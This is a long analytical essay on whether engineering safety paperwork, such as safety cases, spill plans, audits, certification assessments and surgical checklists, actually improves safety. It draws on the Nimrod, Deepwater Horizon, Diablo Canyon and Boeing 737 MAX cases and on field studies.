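The project team then went through the risks that BAE had left outstanding and classed H73 as "Tolerable". This is more troubling, because this time somebody had considered the hazard. People on all sides assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is evidence against frequent faults but much weaker evidence about a rare fire, and the flights before about 1989 gave no information about the permanent refuelling equipment. In November 2004, while the work was still going on, part of the hot-air system burst on another Nimrod. According to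 the review, this should have been a "wake up call".

Rae and Alexander use Nimrod as an example of people setting out to confirm what they already believed. That description fits the project team better than it fits BAE. If the review is right, BAE's silence about the open hazards was closer to deception. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, its home base, took no part in preparing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

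BAE first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This was a fair point about the physical cause, because investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But the criticism of the safety case does not depend on where the fuel came from. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment meant a chance to find the fault was missed, Army Technology reported. The review goes further, concluding that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. That conclusion is more believable than most that inquiries reach in hindsight, because the hazard was already on the list.

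Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to write shorter safety cases in-house, with the people who operate the aircraft, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a 2014 presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator it set up afterwards. The new name would not have done much on its own, but the MAA's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written several years later, says safety cases too often just store evidence without connecting it to the claim that the aircraft is safe.

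### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, reporters and members of Congress read the plan for dealing with an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that BP had filed with its regulator the year before. Its list of sensitive wildlife included walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live in the Gulf. Presumably someone had copied the list from a plan for colder waters. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005.

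At a House of Representatives subcommittee hearing on 15 June 2010, the chairman, Edward Markey, compared the plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. He said their content overlapped by about 90%. The same contractor had helped to prepare all five, and three of the other four also mentioned walruses. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, conceded that this was embarrassing.

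Five companies that drill in the same sea and hire the same boats ought to have similar plans, so the similarity alone isn't damning. The references to walruses harmed only the companies' reputations, but they are good evidence about the review, because anyone who knew the Gulf and read that page would have crossed them out. Either no such person read it, or the people who did thought the plan's contents didn't matter much. The regulator still approved it. If its staff missed the walruses, it is hard to be confident that they checked whether the equipment in the plan could cope with a blowout a mile under water.

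Removing the walruses would have made the plan look more careful without making it any better at collecting oil. Some assessments contain no such obvious mistake. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades meant to seal the well in an emergency, had been analyzed extensively, including in a 472-page risk assessment of its control system alone. The preventer failed because the drill pipe had buckled, making it hard to cut. Rae and Alexander report that the risk assessment had not considered this, and that most analyses of similar equipment probably wouldn't have either. A reviewer could have confirmed that every page was correct without noticing the omission.

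Long before the spill, the sociologist Lee Clarke described plans like BP's as "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He meant plans for disasters that nobody really knows how to control, such as a very large oil spill or a nuclear war. Clarke argued that these plans serve mainly to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that the organisation can cope. Planners often write such plans by treating the disaster as a bigger version of something familiar.

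The problem Clarke describes is worse than the one with the relief valve. In the relief valve case, an engineer could have found the right number by walking over to the heater. With a fantasy document, there may be no right number to find. An honest planner might have to write that the company could not clean up a spill of that size, and nobody wants to put that in an application to drill. Such a plan can still be useful, since a list of boats, contracts and experts may help with a small spill. But success with small spills is weak evidence that the plan would work for a large one.

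### The dispute over safety cases

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned whether people should write safety cases, documents that argue a system is safe, at all. Her main concern was confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. People who set out to argue that a system is safe may therefore tend to find that it is. She suggested that safety cases might do harm even if they cost nothing.

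Habli and colleagues at York, where much of the method originated, reply that some of the criticism wrongly assumes that engineers write a safety case only at the end of a project. The method's designers meant the safety case to be developed alongside the system, while unfavourable findings can still change the design. But Habli and colleagues accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible, perhaps partly because one of them, Rob Alexander, is also Rae's co-author.

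They also argue that safety cases should be judged by whether they work better than alternatives such as detailed standards for engineers to follow, and hardly anyone has measured the effect of either. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish safety cases, but it gives little reason to adopt them.

Unlike Leveson, Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" after Nimrod, provided people use them properly. He endorses advice from Kelly and John McDermid, also at York, that authors should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should state where they still need to act. Kelly and McDermid also thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that an old system's designers should have written at the time.

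Leveson seems right about the bias, but abolishing safety cases wouldn't remove it, because people have also settled on the answer in advance under quite different systems of paperwork. None of the activities that Rae and Alexander found inadequate in their four examples was a safety case. Boeing's analysis was meant to show compliance with numerical targets, and NASA's managers expected engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous before treating it as a threat.

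The York reply is also incomplete, because starting early helps only if someone is looking for problems. Kelly himself complained that projects too often lack people with the skill to challenge the argument.

Habli and colleagues suggest that writing a safety case may work by making engineers understand their own system better, a benefit that would not show up in the finished document. They warn that automating the work could remove this benefit. If they are right, copying could remove it too. An engineer who pastes in a correct assessment of a relief valve still hasn't thought about the heater.

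## Why regulators accept assessments that test little

Regulators can send back an assessment that tests nothing, but they often approve it, as they did with the Gulf spill plans. This happens even at agencies with able and conscientious staff. An inspector mostly sees documents that the company wrote, has a few hours to check them, and can compel the company to act only with evidence that would hold up if the company objected. These limits make it easier to establish that a document is complete than that it is true.

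### What an inspector can see, check and prove

In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) separate two things that people call safety. The safety of work depends on the place, the people nearby, the tools and how someone does the job. "Safety work" means activities such as risk assessments, inductions and audits, which can only make the job safer indirectly.

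Inspectors would like to check how safely work is done, but the work changes from day to day and often happens out of sight. Rae gives the example of a roadside crew maintaining a water system. Even people from the crew's own company have to phone the supervisor to find out where it is, so inspectors never see how the crew works when it isn't expecting a visitor. Regulators therefore check safety work, meaning activities done for the sake of safety, such as assessments. Rae accepts that these activities sometimes make a big difference, but he thinks people rarely know when.

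The company also knows its plant better than an inspector does. In the invented valve case, the staff know about the larger heater, but an inspector would not learn of it from the file. Suppose the inspector has 40 hours for 20 such files. Checking that a file is complete, signed and dated in the right order takes 15 minutes, or five hours for all 20. If reworking one calculation takes ten hours, the inspector has time to rework three, and the other 17 files pass on the paperwork check alone. Meanwhile, a company with an idle plant is losing money and wants an answer.

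The law tends to push inspectors the same way. Legislators can't specify a valve size for every plant, so they require each company to work out what is safe and write it down. An inspector who finds no written procedure can prove a violation at once. But if an engineer followed the written procedure using an out-of-date figure, the inspector has to prove that the figure is wrong and that the error matters, while arguing against people who know the equipment better.

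### Auditing the system instead of the work

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described this pattern in fields well beyond safety in *The Audit Explosion* (1994). As governments left more decisions to organisations, they wanted proof that the organisations were behaving responsibly. Auditors could not watch everything, so they needed records. Organisations made themselves auditable by turning work into standard tasks that leave a document. The auditor then checks the system of control rather than the work it is supposed to control.

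An auditor of management of change, for example, might find the right signatures in 20 change records and report that the procedure works. This can still be a sensible way to use a few days, provided that the company's reviewers catch most unsafe changes. But an audit of signatures would give a strict reviewer and a lenient one the same clean result. (Private auditors often have a further reason to be content with signatures, since the company they audit pays them.)

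Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a separation between formal policy and daily practice, an idea John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out in 1977. An organisation adopts a policy because outsiders expect one, then lets people work much as before. Some shipping companies, for instance, buy standard safety management systems that satisfy auditors but contain procedures that don't fit their ships. This can happen without anyone lying, since the managers may believe in the policy and the crew may believe that their own way is safer.

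Strict enforcement can make decoupling worse. Provan recalls field workers at one company telling him, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." If those workers expect criticism whenever their practice differs from the procedure, they have good reason to hide the difference, and the regulator sees only the procedure.

### Diablo Canyon, 2020

On 23 July 2020, an operator at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, noticed water coming from the pipe rack, a gallery of pipes at Unit 2. The leaking pipe was part of the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies backup water to cool the reactor. Moisture trapped under damaged insulation had corroded the steel and opened a hole a sixteenth of an inch wide. The leak was small, at 3.9 gallons a minute out of 410, and the owner repaired it. But three months earlier, NRC inspectors had reported doing a "complete walkdown" of the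 system, a physical inspection to verify that all of it was correctly aligned and able to work.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Event Inquiry into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System* (2022) compares that report with the plant's electronic door records. During the April inspection, the inspectors spent seven minutes in the Unit 1 pipe rack and none in Unit 2's. The office counted about five hours of direct inspection across both units, while the procedure allots 12 for a complete walkdown. A senior regional official said that when inspectors record an inspection as complete, he trusts that they did it unless he has reason to question their integrity. NRC managers thus relied on their inspectors' records much as inspectors rely on a company's.

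NRC staff disputed the count. Their *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry* puts the figure at 9.5 hours because it also counts reading drawings, procedures and maintenance records as direct inspection. Staff add that inspectors were under pandemic guidance to do as much as possible remotely. Feitel (2022), who was the Inspector General, answers in *Reply to the NRC's Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Event Inquiry* that the NRC's own procedure distinguishes a walkdown from a document review. Feitel's argument is stronger, because the pandemic justified a short visit but did not justify describing it as a complete walkdown.

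However, more hours in April might not have prevented the leak. Inspectors had entered the Unit 2 pipe rack on routine tours in January, February and March without reporting a problem with the insulation. Some NRC staff said afterwards that they would not have treated a dent as a safety issue, because it looked as if an operator had stepped there.

A suspicious inspector would also have had trouble proving anything. NRC inspectors may not remove a plant's insulation. Under the presumption of operability, a system that the owner has declared able to work keeps that status until someone identifies a condition that would substantially impair it. According to NRC staff, the inspectors would have needed clear evidence that the pipe was wet and corroded to make the owner act sooner, and they could hardly get that evidence while the insulation was on. They could still have asked the owner to look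 underneath. One senior regional official thought an inspector probably should have questioned the insulation's condition.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX outgrew its assessment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had similar difficulties with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to add the MAX to that certificate under the Changed Product Rule, which requires a manufacturer to reassess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, but not the rest of the aircraft.

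One addition was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used data from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces how MCAS changed during development. The FAA set up the review after the crashes, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing originally designed the MAX's MCAS for tight turns at high speed. A version already flew on a military tanker, so Boeing's engineers did not regard the function as new. Testing then showed that the MAX needed help at low speeds too. The engineers let MCAS move the stabiliser by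 up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, four times the original limit, according to The SCSC Newsletter (2021), a publication for safety engineers.

The safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added values for low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

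Boeing's engineers saw no need for a new assessment when they extended the system to low speeds, because they considered high speed the critical case. They also thought that repeated activations would be no worse than one, since the pilots would return the aircraft to balance after each.

Their third reason is that Boeing had already analysed a combination of sensor failures, in which the aircraft lost one angle-of-attack reading and got a false one from the other side. The engineers had classed this combination as catastrophic, the most severe rating, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. They therefore missed that MCAS had made a single false reading dangerous, and single failures are far more common than double ones. If each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion.

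On 29 October 2018 a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had believed that pilots could cope, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives that belief some support. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight met the same fault and landed safely, though with instructions from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit and recognised the problem.

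### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, but the details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Boeing had written many of its submissions by revising documents for the previous model, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The certification plans never described the system's extension to low speeds. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant, and Boeing did not single out MCAS. Edison's staff had made a similar decision when they screened the San Onofre generators.

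The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had grown, but key certification engineers did not, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Boeing submitted its formal risk assessment only a few months before certification. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* quotes FAA managers as saying that such timing was not unusual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this was much too late for the FAA to influence the design.

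If an FAA engineer had understood MCAS and objected, they might still have struggled to win the argument. Boeing assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, as the FAA's own guidance said they would. An objector would have had to show that this guidance was wrong when pilots were also facing other cockpit warnings. Boeing had not fully assessed the pilots' workload in that situation, so the objector would have had no ready evidence.

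The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee took the two crashes of a "compliant airplane" as clear evidence that the regulatory system was broken. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure that the aircraft complied, and wanted the FAA to look again at several requirements, including one on how the aircraft behaves near a stall. But it agreed that an aircraft can meet every applicable rule and still be unsafe, because nobody can write rules for every way complex systems interact.

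### When the company's engineers sign for the regulator

The FAA also relied on delegation, in which a regulator lets a company's own staff make findings on the regulator's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, who also had to make the findings the FAA had not delegated. That left about two technical staff, some of them new to the work, for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

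At first the FAA delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would demonstrate compliance. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification to Boeing's engineers, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had initially kept acceptance of the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated that too.

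The delegated engineers acted for the FAA but worked for Boeing. FAA staff interviewed some of them and made a formal finding of undue pressure. A timeline by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, reports that Boeing and the FAA identified concerns about undue pressure at several Boeing sites and that the FAA took formal action in November 2018. Whistleblowers also told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had not listened to engineers with specialist knowledge. This is good evidence that people felt pressure, but it doesn't establish that pressure altered a particular finding about MCAS.

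Boeing's procedures may have made concerns harder to raise with the FAA even when nobody was pressuring the engineers. A delegated engineer with a difficult question had to try to settle it inside Boeing first. The engineer could contact an FAA engineer directly only about technical questions on how to show compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. An engineer with a vague worry about how MCAS might interact with other systems would have had no easy way to raise it informally.

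### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point out that most aviation authorities use it. It gives them access to specialists they could not easily hire, and aircraft would take much longer to certify if a few dozen officials had to make every finding. Aviation's safety record is also excellent. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported, the worldwide average over five years was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years.

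That record is a strong argument against abolishing delegation, but a weaker one for the way the FAA was using it. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and earlier aircraft with decades of service behind their designs also contributed to the record. A low average accident rate is weak evidence of how well delegated staff would assess a new function that changed late in development.

The argument from expertise is stronger, but it applies only partly to MCAS. Boeing had people who understood each part of the system, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not identify an independent safety group at Boeing that coordinated the analyses, and each team assessed the safety of the system it had designed. If the FAA had made the findings itself, people outside Boeing would have done the work, but they had less experience and incomplete documents.

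The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible, but its members knew about the crashes when they wrote it, and an FAA engineer given the same summary might have accepted it. The review held that a regulator can safely delegate a great deal if it stays engaged and keeps adequate oversight, and it did not blame the extent of delegation itself. The FAA could reasonably have delegated findings on familiar parts of the aircraft. With MCAS, it delegated a judgement it did not understand well enough to oversee, and it had relied on Boeing to say whether the function deserved attention.

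### Reforms since the crashes

A regulator that makes its own findings can still depend on the company for evidence. HSToday reported that the FAA made the compliance findings on the redesigned 737 MAX itself, instead of delegating them, before it let the plane fly again in November 2020. But a Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

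The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) credits the committee's investigation with producing a bipartisan law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and it restricts delegation of findings on critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. Both provisions address what went wrong with MCAS, but the FAA still needs enough specialists to recognise bad assumptions.

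The law also created an expert panel to examine delegation at large aircraft makers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against engineers, but that some remained, particularly through pay.

In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all 14. Two were still open in June 2026. One concerned the FAA group that evaluates pilot training. That group had not been fully aware of MCAS because Boeing had removed the description of it from the draft flight manual. The other recommendation was to update the Changed Product Rule to deal properly with new technology in old designs.

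## What studies have found about safety paperwork

The reforms after the 737 MAX crashes are based on the reasonable assumption that better assessments make aircraft safer. Researchers have rarely tested whether any kind of safety paperwork improves safety. Much of what they know comes from accidents, which are a poor guide to how a procedure works on an ordinary day. Studies of audits give a better picture of ordinary work. The strongest evidence comes from field studies that compare work with and without a safety form, and most of it is about surgery.

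### Counting accidents

Laughland's firm, ABB Consulting, searched eMARS, the European Commission's database of major chemical accidents and near misses, and tied only four of 891 accident reports to management of change. The search covered incidents between 1979 and August 2017. The firm tried a wide range of search terms and read more than 100 entries individually.

In one of the four cases, someone used a strainer instead of a filter, with bolts of the wrong length, and ethylene leaked. In another, an electrician died after staff had made many changes to a process involving oxygen. In the third, diesel leaked from a disused length of pipe, and in the fourth, condensate leaked from a badly tightened valve flange. Laughland writes that nobody had used management of change in any of the four, but his summaries support this for only three. He blames the valve leak on a gap in the procedures,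 which did not require staff to remove a tag. None of the four is clearly a case of a completed change record getting a worthless review.

Better reporting would probably raise the total, but even a perfect count would lack a denominator. Suppose that an industry makes 100,000 changes and has 50 accidents, 40 of which follow a change with a poor record. That sounds damning. But if 80,000 of the 100,000 records are poor, an accident follows one poor record in 2,000 and one good record in 2,000, so the quality of the record makes no difference. If only 20,000 are poor, an accident follows one poor record in 500 and one good record in 8,000. The accident reports would look the same in both industries. To tell them apart, someone would have to count the poor records that preceded no accident, and an accident database doesn't contain those. (Even a 16-fold difference wouldn't prove that the records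 prevented anything, since a plant that keeps good records probably also maintains its pumps.)

Inspections partly avoid this problem because they also cover plants that have not had an explosion. Before 2007, accidents, complaints or referrals had prompted 73% of OSHA's inspections under its chemical safety rule, but between 2007 and 2011 the agency ran a programme covering all US refineries, typically spending about 1,000 hours on each inspection. Management of change accounted for 9% of the citations, a smaller share than equipment maintenance, process information, operating procedures or hazard analysis. Inspectors also issued 37 citations for missing or incorrect piping drawings and 24 for the design of relief systems or its documented basis, the kind of record that was out of date in the invented valve case.

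These figures are good evidence that the files at working refineries were often wrong. They don't show whether the refineries with the worst files later had more accidents, and they reflect what an inspector could prove.

### How inquiries judge audits

Audits may miss poor records if they check only whether a safety system exists. Allford's *The process safety audit* quotes the independent panel that examined BP's US refineries after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people on 23 March 2005. The panel said that BP's audits mainly verified that the legally required management systems were in place, and did not appear to establish whether those systems delivered safety. HSE reached almost the same conclusion about the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England later that year. The audits there had checked whether a system existed, but not whether anyone was using it or whether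 it worked.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked for patterns in 44 reports on major accidents. They collected counterfactual statements, in which investigators describe what an audit could have done but didn't, and sorted them into nine kinds of failure in four groups. In the first group, auditors saw a threat but misjudged its importance. In the second, they knew about a problem but did too little as it got worse. In the third, there was confusion about the audit's purpose and scope. In the fourth, auditors focused on paperwork and neglected operations and critical hazards, or praised a company's performance while missing the threat to it.

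Hutchinson and colleagues call that last kind of audit "failing silently". It is close to probative blindness and is probably the most harmful failure on the list, because managers who receive praise have no reason to look again. An audit that finds a problem but is ignored at least leaves a record that someone can return to.

The study carefully analyzes what investigators believe, but investigators write after an accident, when the warning signs are easy to spot. When they say an audit could have caught a corroded pipe, they are guessing about events that didn't happen. Like the four cases Rae and Alexander studied, the sample contains no successes, so it can't show how often audits work.

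### What auditors look for

Some researchers have therefore studied audits directly. *Audit masquerade*, another paper that Hutchinson co-wrote, covers 327 corrective actions, the tasks a company takes on after an audit finds a problem. The Safety of Work, a podcast presented by Provan and Rae, discussed the paper in an episode on whether audits improve workplace safety. Hutchinson's answer to that question was "Possibly, but it depends," and the episode's notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety.

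Laughland's paper summarises nearly 40 recommendations from audits and gap analyses at five sites. Most would improve the change procedure by defining what a change is, tracking open actions, training the users and putting a time limit on temporary changes. Only one, for a British power station, calls for touring the plant and going through its work orders to see whether staff follow the procedure. This isn't surprising, because the clients had asked for reviews of their procedures. But a company could carry out almost all of the recommendations without anyone checking the equipment.

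A corrective action on paper can still prevent an accident. A correct drawing may stop a fitter from opening the wrong pipe, and a time limit may get a temporary bypass removed. Sorting corrective actions into "paper" and "physical" therefore exaggerates how many are useless. A better test is whether anything at the plant will be different once the company has closed the action. Laughland mentions a company that tracked its number of uncompleted changes and cut it from 120 to zero by 2007. Staff may have finished 120 important jobs or only closed the forms.

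Public inspectors have had similar habits. *Assessment of Safety Management Systems of Major Hazard Sites* (Hailwood, Wood and Dräger, 2014) reports on a workshop in Germany in October 2010, where officials from 17 EU countries and four others compared how they inspect hazardous sites. Up to then, a large proportion of inspection work had gone into checking whether companies had implemented procedures and defined responsibilities. Many inspectors were still unsure when a company had demonstrated enough. These are the opinions of experienced officials, not measurements, but they are more credible because the officials were describing a weakness in their own work.

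Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, make a broader case against safety auditing as organisations in South Australia practise it. Allford summarises their objections, which include paperwork for its own sake, auditors who lack competence or independence, and the reduction of an audit to a score. Companies often tie rewards to these scores, which gives site managers a reason to argue about the number instead of learning from the findings. Blewett and O'Keeffe also note that enthusiasm for auditing seems to have grown after audits famously failed to warn of financial collapses. Allford cites a consultant who published two guides in 2004, one on being a good auditor and the other on taking control of an audit away from the auditors.

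Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, suggest that companies keep producing safety documents that have so little effect because some are "enabling devices" that allow work to go ahead. For example, a contract may forbid work from starting until the contractor has a safety plan. The plan then serves its purpose once someone accepts it, whatever the risk on site. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how common such documents are, but it does explain how sensible people can put real effort into a plan that nobody uses afterwards.

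### Whether two auditors would agree

An audit can be useful only if its result depends more on the site than on who conducts it. In *Safety management systems*, Kuusisto (2000) tested how far different observers agreed when using one audit tool in six companies in the United States and three in Finland. He concluded that a tool helps but does not ensure a reliable audit, though nine companies and one tool are a small basis for a general conclusion. Agreement between auditors also would not show that they had found the hazards, since two auditors who only count signatures could agree and both miss an undersized valve.

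Allford surveyed members of the European Process Safety Centre, an industry body, about how they audit. All of them examined documents and observed the plant, all but one also interviewed staff, and most let the audit team decide what to sample. So auditors at large companies do look at more than paperwork, although these multinationals were describing their own practice. *Internal auditing of process safety* (Allford, 2015) reports that about 75% of respondents to a later survey held audits dedicated to process safety, compared with a third in the first. Since 95% of the later respondents also worked for multinationals, neither survey is strong evidence of how small chemical works audit.

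### Taking the cards away

Removing a piece of paperwork and seeing what changes is more informative. Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022) did this in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, a study of "Take 5" cards, on which a worker notes the hazards of a job just before starting it. At a large infrastructure construction project, the cards were compulsory in some periods, optional in others and banned in others. The researchers interviewed and observed workers in each type of period.

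Havinga and colleagues looked for evidence of each of the cards' supposed benefits, which were to improve planning, make workers more attentive, teach them about hazards and help managers know what was going on. They found none. Some workers believed the cards helped, but they tended to think they helped other people, such as newer workers or those doing more dangerous jobs. The researchers suggest that the cards remain in use because they leave a record that people can point to if something goes wrong.

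The study covered one project and did not measure accident rates. A card that makes someone stop on one day in a thousand might save a life without an observer ever seeing it. But defenders usually claim that the cards improve ordinary work, and the study tested that claim well.

There is little evidence that safety paperwork works. In *Safety in Practice*, published by Comcare, the Australian government's workplace safety agency, Kym Bancroft of the water company Urban Utilities says that only one published study supports written risk assessments before a task. She calls that study slightly misleading because the result had a lot to do with the supervisor. She would still keep the assessments and study how to improve them. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) is a later position paper on the subject for the construction industry, but a position paper can't show whether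 removing a form is safe.

Much of this sceptical research comes from a small group of researchers. Rae co-wrote the Take 5 study, the Hutchinson papers and the paper on probative blindness, and presents the podcast. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the Texas City panel and HSE reached similar views about audits independently of him. But the Take 5 study in particular needs to be repeated by researchers who have not spent years arguing that safety work is often empty.

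### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have tested a safety form much more thoroughly, and the results conflict. The form, the World Health Organization (WHO) checklist, has 19 items that the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have given any antibiotics in time.

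*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 operations done before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 done after. The hospitals were in eight countries, some rich and some poor. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

These are very large gains for a one-page checklist, and the study's design leaves room for doubt about how much of them the checklist caused. The researchers compared each hospital only with its own past, so anything else that improved in the same months would have made the checklist look more effective. The staff also knew that researchers were watching, and the study team helped them introduce the checklist.

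In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate of death within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

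One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a Harvard surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued this in an editorial published with the study, although the hospitals had reported almost universal use of the checklist. A smaller study makes his explanation plausible. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at one hospital. The hospital's records showed that every team had completed the checks due before the first cut, but the observers saw no team carry out all of them.

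The study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The statistical margin on the Ontario death rate runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%, or from about 150 fewer deaths to about 20 more across the operations after adoption. The true effect could easily be a benefit within that range, and saving 150 lives in three months would be well worth a few minutes per operation. But the range excludes anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported, so the size of the study can't explain the difference between the two results.

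Hospitals may also have introduced the checklist badly. Three months is a short time for surgical teams to change how they talk to each other, especially if the main instruction was to report a percentage. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) is the best evidence for this explanation. In this Norwegian study, surgical departments at two hospitals started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. The random order makes it less likely that some other change caused the improvement, though staff knew when they were using the checklist.

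The Norwegian trial and the Ontario study are probably both right. Haynes, Haugen and their colleagues measured what a checklist can do when people help a team to use it, while Urbach and colleagues measured what happened when a government required hospitals to report that they used one. Even if the Ontario hospitals didn't really use the checklist, their result is the better guide to what a rule alone will achieve, because a government can make staff fill in a form more easily than it can make them talk to each other.

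Surgical checklists also have advantages that most safety paperwork lacks. The people who could make a mistake go through the checklist together, with the patient in front of them, minutes before they could make it. A change record may pass between offices for weeks, and most of the people who sign it never see the equipment. Good results in surgery are therefore weak evidence that change records work.

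### Safety cases and their rivals

Nobody has run a comparable trial of safety cases. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) describes 20 years of academic writing on the subject with "a near-total absence of evaluation". Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, agree that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and they regard accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The main review of whether safety cases are effective, by Rinehart and colleagues (2017), relies on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience.

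Habli and colleagues point out that poor evidence for a method is not evidence that it fails. Evidence on safety cases is hard to gather because companies rarely publish them or share data, and no senior manager will pay to certify the same railway twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues also think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect at all, because a safety case that did no good would still do some harm by using money the company could have spent on something else.

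They propose that researchers first observe how engineers write and use safety cases, and then compare rival explanations of what the work does. For example, it might help engineers understand their system better, or it might make them overconfident. An observer could look for signs of either in a design meeting, which seems better than waiting for accident statistics.

The alternatives to safety cases are no better tested, so a company that drops safety cases for lack of evidence will have trouble finding a replacement supported by evidence. Leveson, the leading critic of safety cases, introduced her own model of how accidents happen, STAMP, in 2004. Rae and colleagues complain that many people have applied it since but that it has hardly developed. They also say that researchers have yet to find a case where STAMP and a competing model make different, testable predictions. They make the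 same complaint about risk assessment and several other popular methods.

Major accidents are also too rare for the kind of study that worked in surgery. Suppose that one plant in 1,000 has a major accident each year and that a better change procedure would halve the rate. If researchers gave the procedure to 500 of 1,000 plants, they would need about 65 accidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reaching that number would take about 87 years.

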